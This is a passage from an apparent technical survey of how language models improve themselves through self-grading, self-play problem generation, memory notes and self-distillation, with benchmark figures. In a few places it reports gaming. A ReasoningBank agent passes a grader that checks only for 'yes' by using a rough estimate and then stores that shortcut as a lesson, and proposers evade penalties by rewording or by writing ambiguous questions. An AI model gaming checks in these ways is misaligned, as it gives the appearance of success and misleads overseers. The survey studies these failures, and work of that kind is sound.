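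Li and colleagues' results by subject fit this only in part. With trained rubrics and Qwen3-8B as the judge, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 74.3% in mathematics and 49.9% on factual questions. The mathematics figure is high partly because the model can often solve the problem itself and put the answer in the rubric. Accuracy was only 41.7% on instructions with precise constraints, which should be the easiest to check. Language models often make mistakes when counting words or paragraphs, which a program can do easily, so a task that is easy to verify in principle may still need an outside tool.

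Open-ended writing has no fixed standard to grade against. A model may well recognise a better essay more reliably than it can write one, but its preferences then define what counts as better. When Llama 2 judged its own responses, they more than doubled in length, and no one could tell from its scores whether readers wanted the extra text.

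## How a model sets its own tasks

A model that grades its own answers still needs questions, and in most of the experiments so far, people supplied them. A fixed list becomes less useful as the model improves, because GRPO provides no training signal from a question once every attempt at it succeeds. Self-play replaces the list with a proposer, which writes problems for the solver.

In a typical round, the proposer writes a batch of problems, and a filter discards the malformed ones. The solver then attempts each problem several times, and a verifier scores the attempts. Finally, training rewards the solver for right answers and the proposer for problems of a suitable difficulty. As the solver improves, problems that used to earn the proposer a reward become too easy, so the proposer has to write harder ones. Designers have to decide where the right answers come from and which problems should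 earn the proposer the most reward.

### Absolute Zero and the code executor

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one model for both roles and let Python do the checking. Each task starts from a program p, an input i and the output o that the program returns. Suppose the program returns the second-largest number in a list, the input is [4, 9, 7] and the output is 7. Hiding a different part gives a different kind of task:

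- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output and looks for an input that fits. The list [7, 8] would also count, because the executor runs the program on it and gets 7.
- In induction, the solver sees some input-output pairs and a short description, and writes a program that must also work on pairs it hasn't seen.

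For deduction and abduction tasks, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the executor runs the program to compute the output. The proposer can therefore set a problem that it could not solve itself, and the answer will still be right. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or return different outputs on two runs. The researchers supplied only one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After that, the proposer's prompt contained samples of earlier self-written tasks and an instruction to write something different.

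If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

A problem earns no reward if the solver always or never solves it. Among the rest, the formula gives the highest reward to problems that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. For example, a problem solved once in ten attempts earns 0.9, while one solved five times earns 0.5.

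The best-known result comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, the programming version of Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model. Its average over coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2% to 50.4%, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained by reinforcement learning on human-written problems. In coding alone its lead was only 0.3 points, and in mathematics three of the models trained on human-written mathematics problems did better. Its mathematics average still rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it trained only on coding tasks.

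Some of this improvement may come from ability the base models already had. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.8% to 46.8%, but Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 46.7%. Larger models gained more. The coding versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker starting model from Meta, gained 3.2 points.

Training the proposer had a fairly small effect. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and just prompted the model for problems, the ordinary 7B model still reached 45.4%, so about four-fifths of its improvement came without any reward for choosing good problems. A steady supply of varied problems with correct answers seems to have produced most of the improvement.

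### R-Zero and the solver's agreement with itself

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the executor. They made two copies of one base model and trained them in turn, keeping the solver fixed while the proposer learned and the proposer fixed while the solver learned. The proposer writes mathematics questions, the solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. If p̂ is the share of answers that match it, the proposer earns

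r = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

before any penalty for repetition. The table gives both rewards for four rates. For Absolute Zero the rate is the share of correct answers, and for R-Zero it is the share that agree with the most common answer.

| Rate | Absolute Zero reward | R-Zero reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Problems of medium difficulty are good targets because they give GRPO more varied rewards to compare. If a share s of the attempts at a problem succeeds, the rewards have a variance of s(1 − s). This is 0 when none or all of the attempts succeed, about 0.19 when 25% succeed, and highest, at 0.25, when half succeed.

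But R-Zero measures how often the solver's answers agree, which can differ widely from how often they are correct. Its rate can't reach 0%, since at least one of the ten answers always matches the most common one. If all ten answers are wrong but five of them are the same, Absolute Zero would give a reward of 0, while R-Zero would give the maximum reward of 1. An ambiguous question that splits the solver's answers evenly between two readings would also earn the maximum. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to image tasks, argues that the reward captures only the solver's confusion, not whether a problem would help the solver learn to use tools.

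R-Zero safeguards the quality of its questions with a repetition penalty and a filter. The penalty groups questions with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward, so twenty near-copies in a batch of a hundred would lose 0.2 each. The filter keeps only those of 8,000 candidate questions on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree, which removes easy questions and many of the ambiguous ones. Qwen3-4B-Base's average mathematics score fell from 49.1% to 45.8% without the penalty, and to 47.4% without the filter.

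Huang and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero on the same base models and tested a version of R-Zero with an untrained proposer. The table shows average scores, in percent, on seven mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Mathematics, 4B | Mathematics, 8B | General, 4B | General, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 48.6 | 26.3 | 32.0 |
| R-Zero, untrained proposer | 45.0 | 52.1 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
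| Absolute Zero | 46.4 | 52.7 | 29.3 | 34.4 |
| R-Zero | 49.9 | 53.7 | 31.2 | 34.5 |

R-Zero's lead in mathematics is expected, since it practised mathematics while Absolute Zero practised coding. The two were almost equal on general reasoning at 8B. Training the proposer helped the smaller model a lot, but at 8B, questions from an untrained proposer already produced about two-thirds of the gain in mathematics.

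Most of the improvement also came early. The *R-Zero* project page, which gives a slightly lower final average for the 4B model, shows its score rising from 42.6% to 48.1% in the first round, but only to 49.1% by the third. In a fourth round the score fell to 46.5%. Smaller models peaked sooner. The pseudo-labels became less accurate as the questions got harder, which may help explain the decline.

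### Open-ended requests

R-Zero's majority vote can't judge a letter or a travel plan. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, built a reward for such requests without a judge. The proposer writes a request q together with a hint h. The solver first answers without the hint, and the reward measures how much less likely that answer becomes once the solver sees the hint:

δ = (1/T) Σₜ [log π(aₜ | q) − log π(aₜ | q, h)]

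Here a₁ to a_T are the tokens of the original answer, and π is the probability the solver assigns to each token given the ones before it. If the hint lowers every token's probability from 0.5 to 0.4, δ is log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22. If the hint is irrelevant or repeats information the solver already had, δ stays near zero. Further penalties discourage long hints and repeated requests.

The solver then answers again with the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer this answer to the original. Training uses only the half of the pairs with the smaller δ, partly because a very large shift can mean that the hint gave the answer away. The method's weakness is that δ measures change rather than improvement. Even a misleading hint can make the original answer less likely, and nothing in the loop checks that the second answer is better.

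After two rounds, the average over seven scores rose from 33.95% to 35.43% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77% to 43.90% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four of the seven scores come from one instruction-following test. On AlpacaEval, the only test of open-ended conversation, Llama gained 3.7 points and Qwen lost half a point. Qwen's largest gain was on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, even though less than a tenth of its training pairs in the first round were about mathematics. These results are modest evidence that the method improves open-ended writing.

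*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) keeps a judge and trains it alongside the proposer and solver. The judge scores the solver's responses from 0 to 1. The solver's reward is that score, and the proposer's is 1 minus the solver's average score, less a penalty for repetition. To avoid training the judge on its own opinions, the system builds pairs of responses in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer should be better than the proposer's, since only the solver has practised answering. In the other, an answer assembled from solved subtasks should be better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

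The researchers tested these assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the responses. The solver's answers beat the proposer's in 88% of cases at first and in about 66% later. The assembled answers won only 21% of comparisons in the first round and stayed below half until the fourth, so for three rounds most of these pairs trained the judge on the wrong preference. Their win rate then rose to between 70% and 80%.

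J-Zero kept improving for ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two in the same experiments. Its final scores, averaged over Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, were 4.2 points higher than R-Zero's on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points higher on open-ended tasks. Much of J-Zero's improvement came from outside the self-training loop, because its judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that other researchers had trained. With this judge frozen, the 4B model gained 7.8 of its 9.5 points on checkable tasks and 6.8 of its 11.2 on open-ended ones. Updating the judge added the rest, and without those updates progress levelled off after about three rounds.

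### Environments instead of questions

An agent that uses tools needs practice at taking actions and responding to their results, which single questions don't provide. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) have the proposer write whole environments as Python programs. Each program sets up a situation, updates it after every action and defines what counts as success. One might be a word-guessing game with six turns, and another might be a simulated database with tools for changing its records.

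The same model also writes a hint for each environment and then plays the environment with and without it. The difference in average score is the core of the proposer's reward:

r = (average score with the hint) − (average score without it)

In one environment the solver averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, and the proposer is rewarded for the difference of 0.35. A large difference shows that the task is possible but that the solver can't yet do it reliably alone. This reward is zero if the task is impossible, because the hint doesn't help, or if the solver has already mastered it. Unlike G-Zero's δ, the reward depends on results in the environment. It makes up only 40% of the proposer's total reward, and the other 60% favours environments that the solver wins about half the time.

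SPADE gives the model more control over grading than Absolute Zero does. In Absolute Zero, the right answer is whatever the program returns, while SPADE's proposer also writes the rule for success, and the executor applies it even if the rule is bad. The system tests that each program runs, and for tool-use environments a language model also checks that the tools can meet every success condition.

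SPADE raised the average score of the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on eight held-out benchmarks from 50.2% to 58.3%. The best alternative, training on 400 human-designed environments, reached 53.0%. SPADE's gains were largest on computer-generated reasoning puzzles, where scores in three of the four categories rose by 14 to 18 points. Scores on the two AIME competitions rose by only about one point each. In a separate run on tool-use environments, the score on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use, rose from 62.0% to 75.9%.

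### How self-written problems narrow

A proposer is rewarded for difficulty, which gives it little incentive to try other types of problem once it finds one that scores well. Training then makes that type more common. For example, questions about a pump filling a tank, a printer producing pages and a train covering a distance share few words but may all require the same division. A solver that has learned that division gains little from another hundred such questions.

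Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, observed this narrowing in R-Zero with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Nearly all of it happened between the first and second rounds. It did not show up in two common diversity measures: Self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the questions share, and the proportion of questions that differed clearly in meaning from those of earlier rounds. Both stayed flat. Two other measures did reveal the problem by levelling off early. These were the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct types of question a set contains, and a measure of how much a model can learn from the questions. Like Self-BLEU, R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so a proposer can avoid the penalty by rewording the same problem.

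Vocabulary dropout makes a random part of the vocabulary unavailable to the proposer, so it can't rely on a fixed phrase or template. The strongest version blocks a new random 25% of tokens in each batch, except those needed for formatting. Compared with training without dropout, the 8B proposer ended up using 2,868 different tokens instead of 1,881, and 17.6% of its final questions were of useful difficulty instead of 6.4%.

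After five rounds, the 8B solver averaged 43.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, 4.4 points more than the 39.4% from ordinary R-Zero training. The untrained model had scored 38.9%, so ordinary training added only half a point in this experiment. The AMC and AIME 2025 competitions account for about 70% of the 4.4-point gain. Both are small tests, and the AMC score from ordinary training varied widely over the three runs. For the 4B model, blocking 25% of tokens lowered the average from 38.3% to 36.5%, while blocking 15% raised it to 39.3%.

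A further test gives better evidence that the questions had improved. Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from the 8B runs, kept those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh 4B model on each set. The model trained on the vocabulary-dropout questions reached 41.3%, and the one trained on the ordinary questions reached 38.2%. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the difference, because both sets included only questions with confirmed answers.

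Outside text can also keep problems varied. SPADE's proposer reads passages from a collection of 15,000 documents before writing an environment. The Vendi score divided by the number of environments was 0.68 with the documents and 0.04 without them, which means a hundred environments written without the documents were about as varied as four entirely different ones. A version with the documents but without proposer training or a memory of earlier environments scored 0.70, so the variety came almost entirely from human-written material.

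### Why Go is an imperfect model

The rules of Go determine who wins, and they also ensure that every legal position is a real problem. A player can trouble a strong opponent only by finding good moves. Dineen and colleagues argue that language lacks this link between skill and the ability to challenge an opponent, because a proposer can confuse the solver with an ambiguous question or a familiar trick without understanding what makes a problem hard. Their results support the argument. After five rounds of ordinary self-play, the 8B proposer had learned to write questions that earned rewards, but it scored 38.8% on the mathematics benchmarks, almost exactly what it had scored before training.

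Even in games, rules alone don't guarantee variety, so AlphaZero adds random noise to its exploration of moves, and OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2, trained on randomised versions of the game. Go also differs from language in that winning is the whole aim, while solving a self-written puzzle is useful only if the skill carries over to problems that people care about.

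## How knowledge from one task is kept and used in others

A model can carry what it learns from one task to later tasks through its weights or through text that the harness stores. Training the weights can damage abilities the model already had. Stored text doesn't change the weights, but it helps only if the harness supplies the right note and the model applies it correctly.

### Studying a document, then answering without it

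Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Could Autonomously Learn Without External Supervision*, taught models the contents of documents with a two-stage method called Autonomous Learning. In the open-book stage, the model reads a document and writes a question q and an answer aₒ. It then learns to give that answer without the document, by minimising

L_open = −log P(aₒ | q)

which falls as the answer becomes more likely. In the closed-book stage, the model writes another question and answer with the document in view, and then answers the question again from memory. Training uses the same DPO loss as self-rewarding models, with the open-book answer as the better response and the closed-book answer a_c as the worse one:

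L_closed = −log σ( β log[π(aₒ|q)/π₁(aₒ|q)] − β log[π(a_c|q)/π₁(a_c|q)] )

Here π₁ is the model at the end of the first stage and π is the model in training. Suppose a text says patients should take a certain drug with food. If the model answers "with food" while reading and "before meals" from memory, training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. The method treats the answer from memory as worse even when it is right, so some pairs of answers teach the model only a different wording.

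The open-book answer is a pseudo-label, but it has a better basis than a majority vote because the model can see the relevant text when it answers. The knowledge still comes from outside the model, since people wrote and chose the documents. "Without external supervision" here means that no person or stronger model wrote the answers.

The table shows Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy in percent. In the retrieval column, a search program adds four documents to the context of each question, and the model's weights stay the same. The fine-tuning baseline uses questions and answers that a stronger model wrote for 10% of the documents and the model itself wrote for the rest.

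| Test | Before | Next-word training | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Autonomous Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 35.0 | 37.0 | 38.4 | 42.0 | 53.0 |
| MedQA, Chinese | 26.2 | 42.6 | 28.4 | 52.4 | 58.2 |
| MedQA, English | 30.5 | 31.4 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 37.5 |
| CNPLE (Chinese pharmacist exam) | 19.3 | 30.4 | 26.0 | 41.8 | 46.4 |
| Wikipedia, average of five tests | 38.4 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 42.4 | 44.6 |

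The largest gains came on the Chinese tests. Llama 2 had learned mostly from English text, so some of that improvement may come from practice in Chinese. Retrieval still did better on two of the five Wikipedia tests, but it lowered the score on the English medical questions, which suggests that the search often returned unhelpful documents.

The second stage matters most for OpenBookQA, where the open-book stage alone reached only 40.0%. When Ji and colleagues removed the closed-book answer from the second loss, so that the model only trained on the right answers again, accuracy fell below the untrained model's on three of the four science and medical tests. The review therefore seems to help because the model compares its answers with and without the document.

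### Rewriting text so that a model can learn it

Next-word training was the weakest of the three training methods on every test in the table. A sentence such as "The bridge opened in 1932" mainly trains a model to continue that sentence, which does little to help it answer "Which structures in the city date from the 1930s?" Pretraining overcomes this because most important facts appear on the web many times in different wordings, but each fact may appear only once in a small private collection.

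For the library experiment in Yang's thesis, GPT-4 used a method called EntiGraph to write passages that add the missing variety. Each passage links different people, places or ideas, so a fact about one person appears several times, each time next to different facts.

In SEAL, the learner writes the text itself and learns which kinds of text teach it best. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call this training material a self-edit. Given a passage C, the model writes a self-edit SE, usually a list of the passage's implications, and an inner loop fine-tunes the weights θ on it:

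θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

The updated model θ′ then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy determines the reward for the self-edit. In each round, Qwen2.5-7B wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The researchers trained temporary copies of the model on each self-edit, kept the best self-edit for each passage, and fine-tuned the original model to write more like those 50 self-edits.

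Before fine-tuning, the model answered 32.7% of questions about new passages correctly. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised this to 33.5%, and adding implications the model wrote raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of SEAL, fine-tuning with the model's implications raised accuracy to 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% reached with implications written by GPT-4.1. When the model was fine-tuned on 200 passages together, SEAL reached 43.8%.

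Asking the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways, instead of listing implications, did just as well, scoring 49.4% without any reinforcement learning. SEAL training on top of that prompt raised the score to 55.6%, so the method does help, but the prompt alone accounts for much of the gain attributed to learning in the headline comparison.

SEAL also relies on outside supervision, because calculating the reward requires questions with known answers for every training passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write those questions while the passage is still in view, much as in Autonomous Learning. The model also controls only part of the learning process. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL's self-edits can specify only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure applies.

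### Catastrophic forgetting

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that a neural network trained on one task and then another can lose almost all of its ability to do the first. Both tasks use the same weights, and training on the second adjusts them only to improve performance on that task.

A model with a single weight w shows the problem. Suppose task A has an error of (w − 1)² and task B an error of (w − 3)². Training on A sets w to 1. Training on B then moves it to 3, which eliminates B's error but raises A's from 0 to 4. A designer can protect A by adding a penalty for moving away from the old value:

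minimise (w − 3)² + λ(w − 1)², which gives w = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the weight settles at 2 and each task has an error of 1. With λ = 3, it settles at 1.5, so A's error is only 0.25 but B's is 2.25. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability (the ability to keep old knowledge) and plasticity (the ability to take in new knowledge). With billions of weights, a network often has settings that suit both tasks, but training on B alone may miss them because it only reduces B's error. Replay, another common remedy, mixes examples of old tasks into the new training so that errors on those tasks also affect the weights.

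SEAL uses neither remedy. When Zweiger and colleagues had it learn passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse.

### Self-distillation as a gentler update

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, reduce forgetting by training the model on its own writing. In this form of self-distillation, the teacher copy's extra information is a demonstration c, such as a worked answer to the question x. Training minimises

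L = average over y of log[ π(y|x) / π_T(y|x, c) ]

where y is a response the student wrote, π is the student and π_T is the teacher. In practice, a variant that compares the two distributions in the opposite direction worked best. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. A teacher with frozen weights fell behind, and one that copied the student at every step made training unstable.

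Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce someone else's wording, which changes many probabilities unrelated to the new skill. The teacher instead answers in the model's own style. On a tool-use task, the teacher's output distribution was 0.68 nats from the original model's, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. (A nat is a unit of information, and zero would mean identical distributions.) Trained with this teacher, the model learned science questions, tool use and medical questions in turn and kept each skill as it learned the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill deteriorated once the model began training on another.

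Models trained with self-distillation still lost some earlier abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues also had difficulty teaching a direct-answering model to write out its reasoning first, because that requires a large change in how it writes. The teacher must also be good at learning from examples in its context. On the science questions, self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning for a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven points at 14 billion.

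GPT-4o wrote the demonstrations for the science questions, and the researchers kept only responses that reached the known correct answer. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) therefore groups the method with others that use ground-truth information.

### Lessons stored as text

Many agents keep their weights frozen and learn by writing notes. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Agent Workflow Memory, which learns only from successes. After a successful task, a language model summarises the record as a workflow of two to five steps, leaving out the answer and other details specific to that task. The system compares the new workflow with the existing ones to avoid duplicates, and adds the whole collection to the context of every later task.

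ReasoningBank also learns from failures. After each task, the model explains why the attempt succeeded or failed and writes at most three memory items. Each has a title, a one-sentence description and one to three sentences of advice. Before a new task, a retriever selects the most relevant items, so the context doesn't have to hold them all.

Agentic Context Engineering, a method from 2025, puts more emphasis on revision. It keeps a playbook of short, numbered entries, each with a count of how often it has helped or done harm. One prompt has the model criticise an attempt, and another turns the criticism into small edits to the playbook. A program merges the edits and removes near-duplicates. The edits are small because a model that rewrites all its notes at once tends to shorten them and lose useful detail.

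Because their weights stay fixed, these systems can't have catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense. But a bad note can still make an agent fail at a task it could do before.

### When a lesson helps and when it misleads

The instructions for Agent Workflow Memory include an example of how a useful lesson carries over to another task. The first task is to find who has made the most commits (saved changes) to a software project. The agent opens the project's page, clicks "Commits" and then "Contributors", and reads the answer from the list. The stored workflow contains the steps without the names. If a later task is to find the top contributor to a different project, the agent can follow the same steps without searching the site's menus. This works because the two projects' pages have the same layout and the steps lead to the actual data.

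Ye and colleagues traced a harmful lesson in ReasoningBank to a task that asked whether a driver could get from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The map website failed to show a route, so the agent took the coordinates from the page address and used the haversine formula to calculate the straight-line distance, about 21.7 km. It multiplied this by 1.3 to allow for bends in the road, estimated a drive of 20 to 40 minutes, and answered yes. The grading program checked only for the word "yes", so the agent passed.

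The memory model then stored this workaround as a "robust routing fallback". In later travel-time tasks, the agent retrieved the note and estimated distances instead of using the website's route planner. A rough estimate is good enough to tell 30 minutes from an hour, but not to give the exact driving time. The earlier the note entered memory during a run, the more often the agent used it.

The benchmark's own grader correctly passed the answer in this case, but this external supervision did not prevent a bad lesson because it never tested the method behind the answer. Grading errors caused other bad lessons. In one task, the agent correctly reported spending of $0.00, but the grader required "0" and marked it wrong. The agent then stored advice to look for missing purchases in other accounts.

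### Variance and task order

Ye and colleagues tested both memory methods on three sets of web-browsing tasks, using GPT-5-mini and giving the memory model the true pass or fail result. They ran each experiment three times. For WebArena and VisualWebArena, they also tried two random task orders. The table shows the average percentage of tasks passed.

| Task order | WebArena, Workflow Memory | WebArena, ReasoningBank | VisualWebArena, Workflow Memory | VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank |
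|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8 | 54.8 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| Default order | 54.1 | 56.3 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| First random order | 49.1 | 49.8 | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| Second random order | 49.8 | 50.7 | 52.9 | 56.4 |

ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain in WebArena's default order could easily be chance (p = 0.23). In the random orders, it scored about 4.5 points below the agent without memory. The default order often starts with easy tasks, so the agent's first notes tend to come from successes. A random order can put hard tasks first, and notes from confused attempts then affect later tasks. This doesn't explain all the results, since ReasoningBank did slightly better in the random orders on VisualWebArena. The comparison also uses one no-memory score for all three orders, which is fair only if earlier tasks leave the websites unchanged.

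Memory also made results less predictable. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Across all methods and task categories, the standard deviation between runs rose in 17 of 24 cases. A chance success early in a run leads to a note that changes later attempts, which then produce more notes. Memory had a weaker effect on variation with other models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank increased the spread in only 5 of 12 cases.

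ReasoningBank reported a rise from 46.7% to 53.9% on a subset of WebArena with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ye and colleagues tested the same model with a different harness and found a much smaller gain in the default order, from 49.0% to 51.0%. A better harness may already provide much of what the model used to learn from the notes.

Some notes also recommended actions the agent couldn't take, such as calling a programming interface when it had only a browser. The researchers gave the memory model the grading criteria, error messages from the website and clearer instructions about what the agent could do. In the first random order, this raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% without memory.

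### An exam in continual learning

Web-browsing tasks are mostly independent of one another. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which later work depends on earlier work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each with five levels. In one task, an engineer maintains an old processor design. The agent first lists the bug fixes in newer versions, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review, and finally writes a notice to customers. The agent passes a level and moves to the next only if its work meets every item on a hidden checklist, which has 27 items on average.

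The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness. The models' weights stayed fixed, but each agent could carry notes from one task to the next. In the first trial, agents had one attempt at each level. In the second, an agent that failed learned which broad category of the checklist it had missed and could try once more. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the 600 levels in the first trial and 47.7% in the second, where it completed all five levels of 28 tasks. Feedback and a second attempt raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

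The choice of harness made a large difference. The same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in the second trial with the Hermes-Agent harness, compared with 16.8% with OpenClaw. The gap may reflect better memory in Hermes-Agent, but harnesses also differ in how they handle tools and long tasks.

In the second trial, the median share of tasks still in progress fell from 62.5% after the first level to 8.3% after the fifth. This drop alone does not show a failure to learn, because a task continues only if the agent passes each level. An agent that learned nothing and had a 62.5% chance of passing each level would finish 0.625⁵, or about 9.5%, of the tasks. Later levels also have longer checklists, so an agent could improve and still fail more often.

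The exam measures how well agents handle long, connected projects more directly than it measures learning. Files and application records from earlier levels remain available, so an agent can often reopen an old spreadsheet instead of remembering what it contained. The comparison between the two trials measures the combined effect of feedback and a second attempt. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that researchers would have to run the same agents with their memory reset before each task to isolate knowledge kept across tasks.

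### Testing for real integration

A system with integrated knowledge should be able to combine lessons from separate tasks. Suppose an agent learns in one task that a client's financial year ends on 31 March, and in another that the client's report is due 90 days after year-end. If a third task requires the deadline, the agent has to use both lessons to work out that it is 29 June. If the client later moves its year-end to 30 June, the agent's answer should change to 28 September without anyone correcting the deadline. An agent that had saved "the report is due on 29 June" as a separate note might still give the old date.

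Shenfeld and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the contents of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, using questions and answers written by GPT-5. They then asked it indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year. The table shows accuracy in percent. The lenient score accepts incomplete answers that contain no errors.

| Method | Direct questions, strict | Direct questions, lenient | Indirect questions |
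|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word training on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Correct article supplied in context | 91 | 100 | 100 |

Self-distillation did better on indirect questions than on strictly graded direct ones, so the indirect questions were probably easier or graded more generously. The lenient scores on direct questions are therefore a fairer comparison. Fine-tuning scored 15 points lower on indirect questions than on leniently graded direct ones, while self-distillation scored two points lower. This is good evidence that the model could use the new facts beyond the questions it had practised, although the test covered only nine disasters and did not include later corrections to the facts.

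Stored notes can pass the same kind of test if the harness retrieves both relevant notes and the model combines them. Integration depends on what the whole system can do with its knowledge, wherever that knowledge is stored. To test this convincingly, researchers would give the system new tasks that require several earlier lessons, run them in random orders with and without memory, and then retest the old tasks. They would also change one of the earlier facts and check whether every answer that depends on it changes too.

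## How far a model can improve without outside information

Most of the systems described so far receive some outside information during training, such as the output of a code executor or the text of a document. Qi and colleagues at Google studied a strictly closed loop, in which the model has only a set of prompts without answers. They tested how close such a model can come to matching oracle supervision, in which training uses the true answers.

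### Knights and knaves

The prompts were logic puzzles set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In an example from the slides of Qi and colleagues, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Oliver were a knave, Zoey's statement would be true, so she would be a knight. Both parts of Oliver's statement would then be false, which would make his "if and only if" true, but a knave can't say anything true. Oliver must therefore be a knight, which makes Zoey's statement false and Zoey a knave.

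A program can generate any number of these puzzles, each with exactly one solution. The puzzles get harder as the number of people increases, since two people allow four combinations of knights and knaves and eight allow 256. Qi and colleagues trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on 800 puzzles with two to eight, to see whether training on easy puzzles would help with hard ones.

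The same model served as generator and verifier, under different prompts. It wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. In the standard setting, training counted a solution as good if at least 60% of the verdicts were "correct" and bad if at least 60% were "incorrect", and ignored the rest. DPO then made the good solutions more likely than the bad ones.

The researchers also tried three more elaborate versions. In the revision version, the verifier explains what is wrong and the generator tries again, up to four times. The iterative version repeats the basic process on the same puzzles with the newly trained model. The curriculum version trains on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters.

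| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| Own verdicts, one round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Own verdicts with revision | 75.8 | 46.4 | 17.1 | 42.2 |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Own verdicts, curriculum | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| True answers, one round | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
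| True answers, curriculum | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

Qi and colleagues compare all the self-trained versions with the 53.3% in the last row, which gives a gap of roughly 8 to 13 points. But that model was trained in two stages, so a single round of self-training should be compared with 46.6%. When the number of stages is matched, self-training produced about 62% of the gain from training on true answers, both in one round and in the curriculum. The self-training scores are slightly inflated because they come from the best of several thresholds for accepting a solution. The curriculum's score ranged from 40.1% to 44.8% depending on the threshold, and a developer without a labelled test couldn't tell which threshold to use.

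The gains depended heavily on model size. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma rose only from 7.8% to 8.4% with its best threshold, and got worse with the others. Tossing a coin for each identity would score about 7%, so this model had almost no skill to build on. The 12-billion-parameter version rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with revision, nearly matching the 53.6% it reached with true answers. Revision gave self-training an advantage in that comparison, because the run with true answers only selected among first attempts.

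The result also varies between model families. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 17.3% to 19.4% when trained with its own verdicts and to 30.6% when trained with true answers, so self-training produced about a sixth of the gain that true answers did.

The 4B model improved even with a very poor verifier. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, the verifier accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the incorrect ones. Correct solutions therefore made up 55% of those it accepted and 45% of those it rejected. Over many training pairs, this small difference was apparently enough to improve the model. After one round of training, the verifier's accuracy rose from 55% to 72%. The 1B verifier barely distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones, accepting 16 and 15 respectively.

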